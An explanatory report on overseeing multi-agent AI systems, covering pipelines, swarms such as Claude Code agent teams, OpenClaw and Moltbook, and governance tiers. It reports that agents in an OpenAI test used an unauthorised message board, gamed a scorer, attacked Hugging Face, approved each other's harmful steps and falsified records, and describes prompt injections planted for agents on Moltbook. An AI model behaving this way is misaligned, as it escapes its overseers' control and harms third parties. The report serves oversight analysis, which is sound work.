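HubSpot's *Agent Tools* distinguishes workflows, which follow a fixed order, from agents, which plan the order of their tasks. A user can also run an agent inside a workflow. The developer then fixes the order of the stages, while the agent's model chooses the steps within its stage.

Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but that agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. On the scale of user roles, they rate Breeze at L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent and at L5 once events trigger it. For example, a sales manager might have an agent research every new customer and add a summary to the customer's record. She has a lot of control over the design, but she chooses the trigger, the tools and the approval rule once, before she has seen any summaries. The agent might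 then run 200 times overnight.

The same division appears across the 13 enterprise products in the AI Agent Index. Eight let users build agents on a visual canvas. Staufer and colleagues list six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, whose agents can start after an event such as a new email and finish without human involvement. HubSpot Breeze isn't among the six despite its L5 rating, so the true number is probably higher. Three of the four autonomous products without a documented way to stop them are enterprise platforms (HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). Enterprise products had the largest gaps in safety information, with nothing public for 69 of 104 fields.

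Breeze's tools mostly work on a company's own data, and Staufer and colleagues regard this limited reach as a natural sandbox. But how limited the reach is depends on how a company uses the platform. In HubSpot's current workflow builder, a Slack message can start a workflow that changes a Google Sheet or runs custom code. According to HubSpot (2026), apps in its marketplace can't deploy a new agent tool until it passes review. But a reviewer can judge only the tool itself, and the customer decides which event triggers it and whether anyone has to approve the result.

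### How errors add up

Suppose each of the insurer's five stages is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, meaning that an error at one stage makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five stages are right is then

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Out of 1,000 claims, about 226 would contain at least one error. If a check after each stage catches and corrects 60% of the errors, the error rate per stage falls from 5% to 2%, and the chance of a fully correct run rises to

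0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

Many checks can detect an error but can't correct it. The code that notices an empty field doesn't know what should be in it. If the checks stop the run instead, the results change:

| Out of 1,000 claims | Finish correctly | Go to a handler | Finish with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 774 | 0 | 226 |
| Checks correct 60% of errors | 904 | 0 | 96 |
| Checks stop the run for 60% of errors | 774 | 141 | 85 |

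Stopping lets slightly fewer wrong results through than correcting, because a claim with two errors has two chances to be stopped. But somebody has to deal with the 141 stopped claims, and real checks also stop some correct results. If each check wrongly stopped 2% of them, only about 700 claims would finish correctly without a handler's help.

Real errors are seldom independent, and without checks this can raise the share of runs that succeed. If the same 50 badly scanned claims cause an error at every stage and the stages handle all the others correctly, each stage is still right 95% of the time, but 95% of runs succeed instead of 77%. At the other extreme, if no claim ever has more than one error, 75% succeed.

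Dependence does more damage when a check tends to miss the errors its stage makes. A second model might also read 03/06 as 6 March and confirm the date. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about three times in five. If the insurer's checks caught only 20% of errors for this reason, the success rate would be 82% rather than 90%. A simple rule that flags incidents more than 60 days old would catch the wrong date no matter which model had read the invoice.

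Where an error occurs in the pipeline also matters. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The insurer therefore has good reason to put its best check right after intake rather than count on the assessment agent to catch a wrong date.

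### The 14 types of failure in the MAST study

The arithmetic treats all errors alike. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies what goes wrong when agents work together on programming, mathematics and general tasks. It draws on 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The classification, called MAST, was developed through close analysis of 150 traces with the help of expert annotators. Annotators who labelled traces separately reached an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A language model then labelled the full collection, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

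| Category | Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task instructions | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting differently from the stated reasoning | 13.2% |
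| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

A run can contain several failures, so these figures don't show how many runs failed in each way. They also aren't specific to pipelines, since only one of the seven frameworks, MetaGPT, works like an assembly line.

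A pipeline might avoid some of these failures by giving each stage its own context. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the types (repeating a step, losing the history and restarting the conversation) depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. Together they make up about a fifth of the failures. However, an agent can still repeat a step within its own loop.

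A fixed order doesn't remove the verification failures. Cemri and colleagues worked with ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, and added a step that checks the program against the task's overall goal. ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches MAST's three categories to three places for checks: the instructions for each agent, the handoffs, and the criteria for the final result. The insurer's pipeline lacks a proper check of the final result, because the code at stage 5 compares the letter with the payment but nothing compares either with the customer's original claim.

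Later studies with newer models raise doubts about what the shares mean. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. With Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. Repeated steps, the most common failure type in MAST, may therefore often be a normal part of trying things out rather than a cause of failure. GPT-OSS-120B had higher rates of nearly every failure type in its failed runs, which suggests the shares also depend on the model.

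*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that language models can attribute the same failure to different causes even when given the same information. MAST's shares are based on labels from a language model, so small differences between the shares mean little. *MAESTRO* also found that wrong runs often finish without any error signal, so a pipeline that stops only when the software crashes would not catch these runs.

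*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such case in a sequential pipeline for estimating a probability. The later stages didn't check whether the earlier stages' evidence had any substance, and the pipeline produced a confident answer. In the insurer's pipeline, an assessment agent could similarly write a convincing justification for a payment based on an invoice that the intake agent had misread.

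### Overseeing five agents or one

The insurer could instead give one autonomous agent all the tools and let it handle each claim from start to finish. That system would be easier to follow in some ways, because all of its actions would be in one trace, whereas the pipeline spreads them over five. Reid and colleagues consider it trivial to identify the responsible agent when there is only one. An autonomous agent that noticed the date on the invoice just before payment could also go back and correct it, while the pipeline can go back only if a developer has built a way to do so. An experiment with five architectures later found that splitting sequential work among agents can also reduce accuracy.

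Still, the pipeline is probably easier to oversee for routine claims, mainly because every run produces the same intermediate results in the same places. A supervisor can count how many claims stage 2 refuses because the policy had not begun. If that number doubles in a week, she can check 20 of those claims for misread dates. An autonomous agent may take the steps in a different order for each claim and record its reasons in different words, so she would have to read whole traces to compare them.

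The stages are also easier to test. The insurer can test the cover agent on 200 old claims with known answers without running the other four stages. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that components that each work as designed can still cause failures together, so separate tests aren't enough. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting faults at handoffs to see whether the rest of the system contains them. With a pipeline, the insurer can run both kinds of test and knows beforehand which handoffs to include.

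An investigator can work backwards from a wrong payment to the first wrong result. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that existing methods for diagnosing failures rely mainly on traces and don't explicitly use information about which agents communicate. In a pipeline, the developer has already specified this. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that a fixed system often has a limited range of failures, which tend to recur. If so, correcting how the intake agent reads dates would prevent many later errors.

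These advantages come from the fixed order and the separate tools, but a company could give a single agent some of the same protection. For example, it could require approval before the agent uses the payment tool, or have the agent fill in the same fields for every claim. Each added requirement makes the single agent more like a pipeline. A fixed order may not suit unusual claims that need several rounds of investigation, and a person may have to do much of the work on them anyway.

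People also need to check the pipeline's results. If the insurer removes the approval at stage 3 and lets each new email start a run, it may oversee the pipeline less closely than a developer who watches one autonomous agent work. At ten minutes each, the 141 stopped claims would take a handler almost 24 hours to review, in addition to the time she spends approving payments over £1,000. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers.

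## Swarms of equal agents run by one organisation

Unlike agents in a pipeline, agents in a swarm of equals decide during the run who passes work to whom. Many systems called swarms have an agent that assigns or reviews the others' work, so a person can read and correct that agent's plan in one place, which isn't possible in a swarm of equals.

### What people call a swarm

OpenAI released a library called Swarm in October 2024 as an educational experiment and replaced it with its Agents SDK in March 2025. Developers gave each Swarm agent its own instructions and tools. An agent could hand the conversation to another agent, whose instructions and tools then replaced its own. For example, a shop's reception agent could hand a complaint to a refund agent. The agents took turns controlling the conversation, with only one active at a time.

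Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, uses "swarm" to mean large-scale delegation. Its "agent swarm", introduced with the Kimi K2.5 model in January 2026, has a main agent that splits the task among up to 100 subagents, which work in parallel and report back to it.

The UK's environment department, Defra, tested what it called a managed swarm in January and February 2025. According to Defra's *Agent swarms*, an orchestrator directed three specialist agents that reviewed farming policy documents. One assessed the writing, one looked for missing information and one flagged vague requirements. The orchestrator chose the next specialist based on the discussion so far, and every agent could read the whole conversation. A human reviewer then approved the analysis or sent it back for more work, and a limit on tool calls prevented the agents from running indefinitely. Defra expected the group to produce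 better analysis than a single agent, but the trial doesn't show whether it did because the team had not yet worked out how to measure quality.

A research system from October 2026 has "swarm" in its name but a hierarchy in its design. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *AutoSwarm*, describe how a planning model picks the team and decides who supervises whom before the work starts. The supervisors then divide the work into units. Each unit has a responsible agent, an expected result and conditions for accepting that result. A unit can start only when the results it needs have passed review:

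accepted(h) = h meets its conditions AND the reviewer approves h

ready(g) = accepted(h) for every unit h that g needs

If one agent collects a company's revenue figures and another uses them to value the company, the valuation can't start until a reviewer has accepted the figures. If the first agent fails, its unit closes without being accepted, and the valuation still can't start. Li and colleagues report that this system completed more tasks than single agents and other multi-agent frameworks on tests of programming, planning and financial analysis. However, the reviewer is normally the supervising agent, so these checks aren't human oversight.

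Claude Code's agent teams are closer to a swarm of equals. One session leads the team, but the others, called teammates, can message each other and choose their own tasks. Osmani calls these teams swarms in *Claude Code Swarms*, even though they have a lead.

| System | Which agent is in charge | How the other agents communicate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Swarm library | Whichever agent holds the conversation | They take over the conversation in turn |
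| Kimi agent swarm | The main agent | They report to the main agent |
| Defra's trial | The orchestrator | They read a shared conversation |
| AutoSwarm | Supervisors, chosen before the work starts | They send messages and share a record of progress |
| Claude Code agent teams | The lead, though teammates can choose tasks | They message each other and share a task list |

### How peers coordinate in Claude Code

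Agent teams are experimental, and developers have to turn them on. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends them for work that several agents can explore at once, such as looking for the cause of a bug. Suppose some of the shop's customers are being refunded twice. A developer asks for three teammates, one to investigate the payment code, one the email handling and one the order database.

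The lead creates tasks in a shared list, where each task is pending, in progress or completed. If the task "fix the bug" depends on "find the cause", no teammate can claim it until "find the cause" is completed. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished one can take the next. Claude Code uses a file lock during each claim so that two teammates can't take the same task.

Teammates also message each other. Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on the developer's computer, and the others can write to it using the agent's name. If the database teammate finds duplicate orders, it can ask the payment teammate whether the code checks for them, without going through the lead. When a teammate finishes, Claude Code automatically sends its final answer to the lead.

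The project's files are a third channel. A teammate that changes the payment code changes what the others will read, even if it sends no message. Two teammates that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic recommends giving each one its own set of files.

This coordination sometimes breaks down because teammates fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. The lead may also wrongly conclude that the team has finished. Anthropic suggests having teammates try to disprove each other's theories about a bug, because a single agent tends to stop at the first plausible explanation. This seems sensible, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support it.

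Teams can also form without a request from the developer. When the feature is on, Claude Code turns any subagent that the lead gives a name into a teammate, without asking for confirmation. Subagents and teammates also differ less than before, because named subagents can now message each other without a team.

Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates and sets no fixed upper limit. The developer can open any teammate's session, send it instructions or stop it. If she instead asks the lead to shut a teammate down, the teammate can refuse and explain why. A teammate that agrees still finishes its current tool call first, so if that call makes a payment, the shutdown request won't prevent it.

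### How one agent's tool becomes available to all

Suppose a swarm has n agents, and Tᵢ is the set of tools that agent i has permission to call. If every agent can reach every other, directly or through others, the cautious bound from Miller's work is the same for all of them:

tool authority of each agent ⊆ T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ

If the shop adds an agent that can delete customer accounts, the other agents in the swarm may also be able to cause a deletion, even though their own permissions haven't changed. The shop would have to review the whole swarm each time it adds a tool to one member.

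An agent can trigger another agent's tool through a shared task list or file. If the mail agent adds "refund £40 on order 1182" to a shared task list and the payment agent carries out that task, the mail agent has caused a payment without contacting the payment agent. Permission to write to the list therefore works like permission to pay, unless something checks the task before the payment goes through. The same applies to a shared file if the payment agent reads amounts from it.

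In Claude Code, a developer can restrict a teammate to a list of tools. But when teammates run inside the main terminal, as they do by default, the messaging tool stays available even if the developer leaves it off the list or tries to block it. She can therefore deny the email teammate the payment tool, but she can't use these lists to stop that teammate from messaging the payment teammate to request a refund.

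Connecting a payment service to only one teammate is also harder than with subagents. A teammate in the main terminal ignores the service connections in its definition file and instead loads those in the project's or user's settings. The other teammates load the same connections, so the shop needs tool lists or deny rules to keep them from using the service.

Soldani counts messages from peers as untrusted input, alongside web pages and tool results. Claude Code partly treats them this way. It tells the receiving agent that a message comes from another agent, not from the user. A teammate can't approve an action on the user's behalf, and a teammate that has been refused an action isn't allowed to get around the refusal by passing the action to another agent. In auto mode, the classifier also reviews each message before delivery and doesn't accept one agent's claim that the user has approved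 something. Anthropic describes this check only for auto mode.

When a teammate needs permission, the request appears in the lead's session, where the developer answers it herself. With five teammates, she may get requests from all five, so Anthropic suggests approving common operations in advance to reduce interruptions. Like subagents, teammates normally start in the lead's permission mode.

If the lead is in plan mode, a new teammate must submit a plan before it can change anything. Anthropic says Claude Code approves this plan as soon as it arrives, without review by the lead or the developer. The teammate's later edits and commands still need whatever permission its mode requires.

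### How many pairs a person would have to follow

Each of n agents can communicate with n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

| Agents | Links if all messages go through a lead | Possible pairs among equals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 | 19 | 190 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 |
| 1,200 | 1,199 | 719,400 |

When a lead agent relays every message, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the lead's log contains all the messages. Among equals, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, and no agent's log contains all the messages. With 1,200 agents, a supervisor who spent one second on each possible pair would need more than eight days without a break to look at them all once.

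The formula gives a maximum, since most pairs in a large group never exchange a message. But a supervisor doesn't know beforehand which pairs matter. If the agents use a shared board instead of private messages, she can find the messages in one place. But any of the other 1,199 agents might have read a given message and acted on it, and she has to look in their logs to find out which ones did.

When a session ends, Claude Code deletes the folder containing the team's mailboxes but keeps the task list. Someone investigating a duplicate refund a week later would have to reconstruct the discussion from the agents' transcripts, which is probably manageable when the team is a lead and three teammates.

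### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a much larger swarm that nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack software, and launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

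METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents began looking for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer was less strict than they assumed, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

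OpenAI trains some agents to work together, and it believes this training also led agents to communicate where they weren't supposed to. Contact often began when one agent left a note for itself and another agent found it.

The agents started as equals, but some soon became coordinators. One of them sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Nobody at OpenAI had appointed it, so the staff had no reason to watch it more closely than the others.

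The agents also developed something like approval gates. They used messages such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop each other from interfering with shared work. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. In another, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, which the first took as authorisation to continue. No person gave these approvals, but the agents treated them much as if one had. Claude Code's classifier is supposed to reject this kind of message.

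After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. A valid signature proved which agent had sent a message, but not that the agent had the right to give orders. METR also found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that refused

Some agents declined to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the others' behaviour was "clearly unethical", and OpenAI describes such agents as having "walked away". Others stayed and objected to particular tactics. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering. A few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

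Neither organisation gives a count of the refusals, but refusal was uncommon among the agents that had the opportunity to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it started, over 90% joined, although some may have done so only briefly. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join, but many of them may not have been running at the time.

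A few refusals can't protect anyone if the other agents can do the same thing. Suppose each agent refuses a harmful request with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is

0.99ⁿ

For five agents this is about 95%, and for 1,200 it is about six in a million. Real agents aren't independent, since many run on the same model and they influence each other through messages. If the same consideration makes all of them refuse, the group is safer than the formula suggests. In July, however, the messages pushed agents towards taking part. A company that runs a large swarm can't rely on each agent's judgement, so it needs limits on the tools.

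### Reading 70,000 messages

The investigators had 70,000 messages and files, which would take one person about 15 working weeks to read at 30 seconds each. They also had around 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

METR considers this a serious limitation. The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they wrote more than a thousand pages of reports that were hard to check. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When the researchers had one analysis agent review another's account of a deceptive action, the reviewer suggested the account might be too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

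The transcripts weren't completely reliable either. About 7% contained actions that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases METR found were small tests. A record of tool calls is reliable evidence only if the agents can't alter it.

METR still thinks that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. Its researchers were also working after the run, while anyone trying to intervene during it would have had to keep up with the agents' messages. In the first three hours of the main message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, about one every nine seconds.

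Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the attack, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Oversight failed partly because what some employees had seen didn't reach the people who could have stopped the test.

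### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew the research model that had driven most of the attack and paused part of the training of its latest models. It also began isolating its test systems more strictly and further restricting their internet access. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its main safety rules.

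The most important change for oversight is that OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. The software alerts researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that half hour, a swarm posting at the rate of those first three hours would post about 200 more messages. OpenAI wants the system to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

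OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. These changes address two causes of the incident, but the company has not yet shown how well they work in a large group of agents.

### What the incident shows about deployed products

OpenAI had switched off or left out many of the safeguards that protect its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The incident therefore can't show how often agents in deployed products would behave like this.

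In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

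OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for and had improved the monitoring specifically to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. METR didn't test the safeguards, but it thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

In late September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the attack as the most severe activity of this kind that the company had identified from its models. The 100-fold reduction depends partly on ChatGPT's harness and instructions, so it may not be a good guide for a business that builds its own swarm. Such a business would have to measure the effect again if it connected the same model to its own harness.

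## Swarms whose agents have different owners: OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenAI could shut down the swarm of July 2026 because it owned every agent in it. Nobody had that power over Moltbook, a website opened in late January 2026 where AI agents posted and commented while people watched. Thousands of people had agents there, and most of the agents used OpenClaw, a free program for running an agent on one's own computer.

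### An agent with its owner's accounts

The developer Peter Steinberger first released OpenClaw in November 2025, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). It has also been called Clawd and Moltbot. OpenClaw is a harness that the owner connects to a model such as Claude or Gemini. According to India TV's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, a social network built for AI agents*, it keeps running in the background and can work directly with the owner's files and messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. Owners have used it to check in to flights, deal with customer service and manage personal accounts.

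Text files shape how the agent behaves. One of them, SOUL.md, contains principles such as "private things stay private". The owner can also install skills, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. These files only guide the model, but the accounts and permissions the owner has granted determine what the agent can do.

Those limits can be very wide. Reid and colleagues mention Meta's director of alignment, who wrote on X that she had watched her OpenClaw agent delete all her emails. They also describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to open a new chat connection on Telegram. The OpenClaw agent then accepted messages from a bot the attacker controlled.

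### How an agent joined Moltbook

To join, an owner told the agent to read Moltbook's instructions. The agent registered itself, and the owner was supposed to confirm the account by email and with a post on X. Following the instructions, the agent also added Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of things it does at regular intervals. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the agent downloaded a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and followed it step by step. It looked at recent posts and might comment or write a post of its own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives an interval of at least four hours for the site's first two weeks.

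The owner therefore granted the tools, but Moltbook's operator wrote some of the instructions and could change them at any time. By Miller's cautious bound, anyone who controlled the instruction file had authority over every tool of every agent that downloaded it. The real authority was probably smaller, because a model might refuse a strange instruction and some owners had granted very little.

Posts by other agents were another way to reach those tools. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam, who found 506 attempted prompt injections on the site in 72 hours. Such injections may contain instructions for the reading agent to upvote a post, follow an account or run a command that includes its own credentials. For a time, anyone could also edit existing posts, so a post could become malicious after someone had checked it.

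*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts urging other agents to do something were common, and that the risky ones were more likely to draw objections. The study covered only what agents wrote, not what they did with their tools, so it can't show how many agents followed such instructions or whether the objections stopped any of them.

### Who could stop what

Matt Schlicht, who runs an AI shopping company, built Moltbook in a weekend by having an AI write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. The security company Wiz soon found that anyone could access the site's database. It contained the keys of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. While the database was open, readers could not tell from the name on a post which agent had written it, or whether an agent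 had written it at all.

The operator took the site offline for about 44 hours and reset all the keys. This stopped the posting, but the agents could keep running on their owners' computers, with access to the same email and files.

| | What they controlled | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's owner | Its tools, accounts and skills | That agent |
| Moltbook's operator | The site, its rules and the file agents downloaded | Posts, accounts and the whole site, but not the agents |
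| OpenClaw's developers | The program's code | No agent directly, since they didn't host the agents |
| The company supplying a model | Access to that model | Agents that depended on it, if the company could identify them |

### How many agents were active

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents in its first days. Wiz found that they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each, and that nothing prevented one person from registering thousands with a simple script. Li counted 55,932 agents that posted or commented in the first two weeks, and 82% of them posted fewer than five times.

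The agents rarely conversed. Almost 94% of the comments Li collected replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on a post by the first in only about 1% of cases, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. That 1% is probably too low, because Li had the full text of only 11.6% of all comments and could count a returned comment only if it was among them. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of theirs on that day. When several of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests an automated script.

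*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents barely adapted to one another and that none had a lasting influence on the rest. At OpenAI, by contrast, some agents became coordinators within days. Those agents had similar tasks and a reason to divide the work, while most of Moltbook's agents had no shared task.

### How much people directed

In its first week Moltbook made headlines with posts about machine consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and a manifesto against humanity. To find out whether people were behind such posts, Li measured how regularly each agent posted, using the coefficient of variation (CoV):

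CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours between posts also averages four hours, but its CoV is 1.3. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people, assuming that an agent left alone follows its heartbeat while people prompt it at irregular times. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

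Li also traced six popular themes to their first appearance and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. One theme, writing about "my human", came from Moltbook's own instructions.

The measure has a weakness, because an agent can check the site regularly without posting each time. If it posts on each check with probability p, independently of the other checks, then

CoV = √(1 − p)

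An agent that posts on half its checks has a CoV of about 0.71, so Li would not class it as autonomous even if nobody ever prompted it. To be classed as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its checks. Owners who switch off their computers at night also make the gaps between posts more irregular. The true share of autonomous agents may therefore have been well above 15.3%. But a person can also choose the content and have a script post it on schedule, which would look autonomous.

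Li checked the method mainly against the shutdown. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which fits the idea that attentive owners entered the new keys first. Over the next few days, the autonomous share rose to 47.9%. Li says this was because these agents needed no manual reconfiguration, but that contradicts Li's own account of the reset, in which every agent needed a new key. The study is good evidence that people prompted much of what made the news, but its percentages are rough.

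Prompting an agent is also different from overseeing it. An owner who asks her agent for a post about consciousness may not know what else the agent read on the site, or what it did afterwards with her email.

### What has become of OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenClaw was to move to a foundation and remain open source, with OpenAI's support. By August, Microsoft had built a personal agent called Scout on OpenClaw's technology, adding security and administrative controls for companies.

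Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March and hired its founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr. According to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*, a Meta executive praised the site for creating a registry in which agents are verified and "tethered to human owners". But on 1 October, only 214,000 of the 2.92 million agents the site reported, or 7.3%, were verified and linked to a person, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026).

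Exame, a Brazilian magazine, also analysed a sample of 24,538 posts. The ten busiest accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% when the site was new. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the published limit is one post every half hour. Posts about consciousness had become rare, and more than a quarter of all posts now discussed how to build agents. Some of the most popular posts in September were about approvals that should expire and tool calls that stay in a queue after losing their authorisation.

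### Three tiers of common governance

In an August 2026 report for the Australian AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues sort such systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. In federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, set by agreement among themselves or by a platform. In open environments, there is no common authority.

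| | One organisation | Several organisations with shared rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attribute an action | The organisation, if it logs each agent separately and records whom it works for | The participants together, if they share an identity system and can join their logs | Each owner for its own agent. The other side's identity may be false |
| Who can withdraw a permission | The organisation, for every agent | Each organisation for its own agents. The shared framework can provide for excluding a participant | Each owner for its own agent. Others can only refuse to deal with it |
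| Who can halt the system | The organisation | The platform or a body the participants have set up, if the shared infrastructure includes a way to pause it | Nobody |

These are the powers available in each tier, but an organisation may fail to use them. OpenAI governed every agent in July and still took about a week to notice the attack.

Moltbook has an operator and posting rules, which would put it in the middle tier. But in its first weeks, the operator couldn't reliably tell who had written a post, and one person could control hundreds of agents, so in practice the site had almost no common authority.

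A company can also misjudge its tier. The shop from the earlier examples governs all the agents in its refund system. But if a customer has her OpenClaw agent write the complaint, the system includes an agent that the shop neither governs nor knows about. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may overlook such agents when they design a system for human customers. If the shop can't rely on its customers to follow its terms, it is operating in an open environment.

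### Buying servers on a marketplace

In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company sends an agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, the company realises it meant to authorise only $10,000 and corrects the limit. But its agent checked the limit only once, at the start. Suppose the agent now agrees to pay $14,000.

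If the marketplace has a shared identity system, both companies can establish whose agents made the deal. Each company can sign the records of what its agent did, and together the records show the order of events. The company's own log shows that it lowered the limit before its agent agreed to the price.

Only the buyer can change its agent's limit, though the marketplace could suspend the agent from trading. Neither step cancels the deal, and the seller may already have shipped the servers. A cooling-off period would give the company time to cancel. Without one, it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

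The marketplace could also pause all trading if many agents began behaving harmfully at once, for example by rushing from one seller to another after each price change. A buyer or seller can stop only its own agent. Reid and colleagues present these measures as options, so a real marketplace may lack some of them.

### Buying the same servers on the open web

Suppose the company's agent finds a seller through a web search. The company still has its own log, but it may not be able to tell who runs the seller's agent. One party could use three identities to submit three competing quotes, which is known as a Sybil attack. Signed agent identities would help only if the seller used them and the company had reason to trust their issuer.

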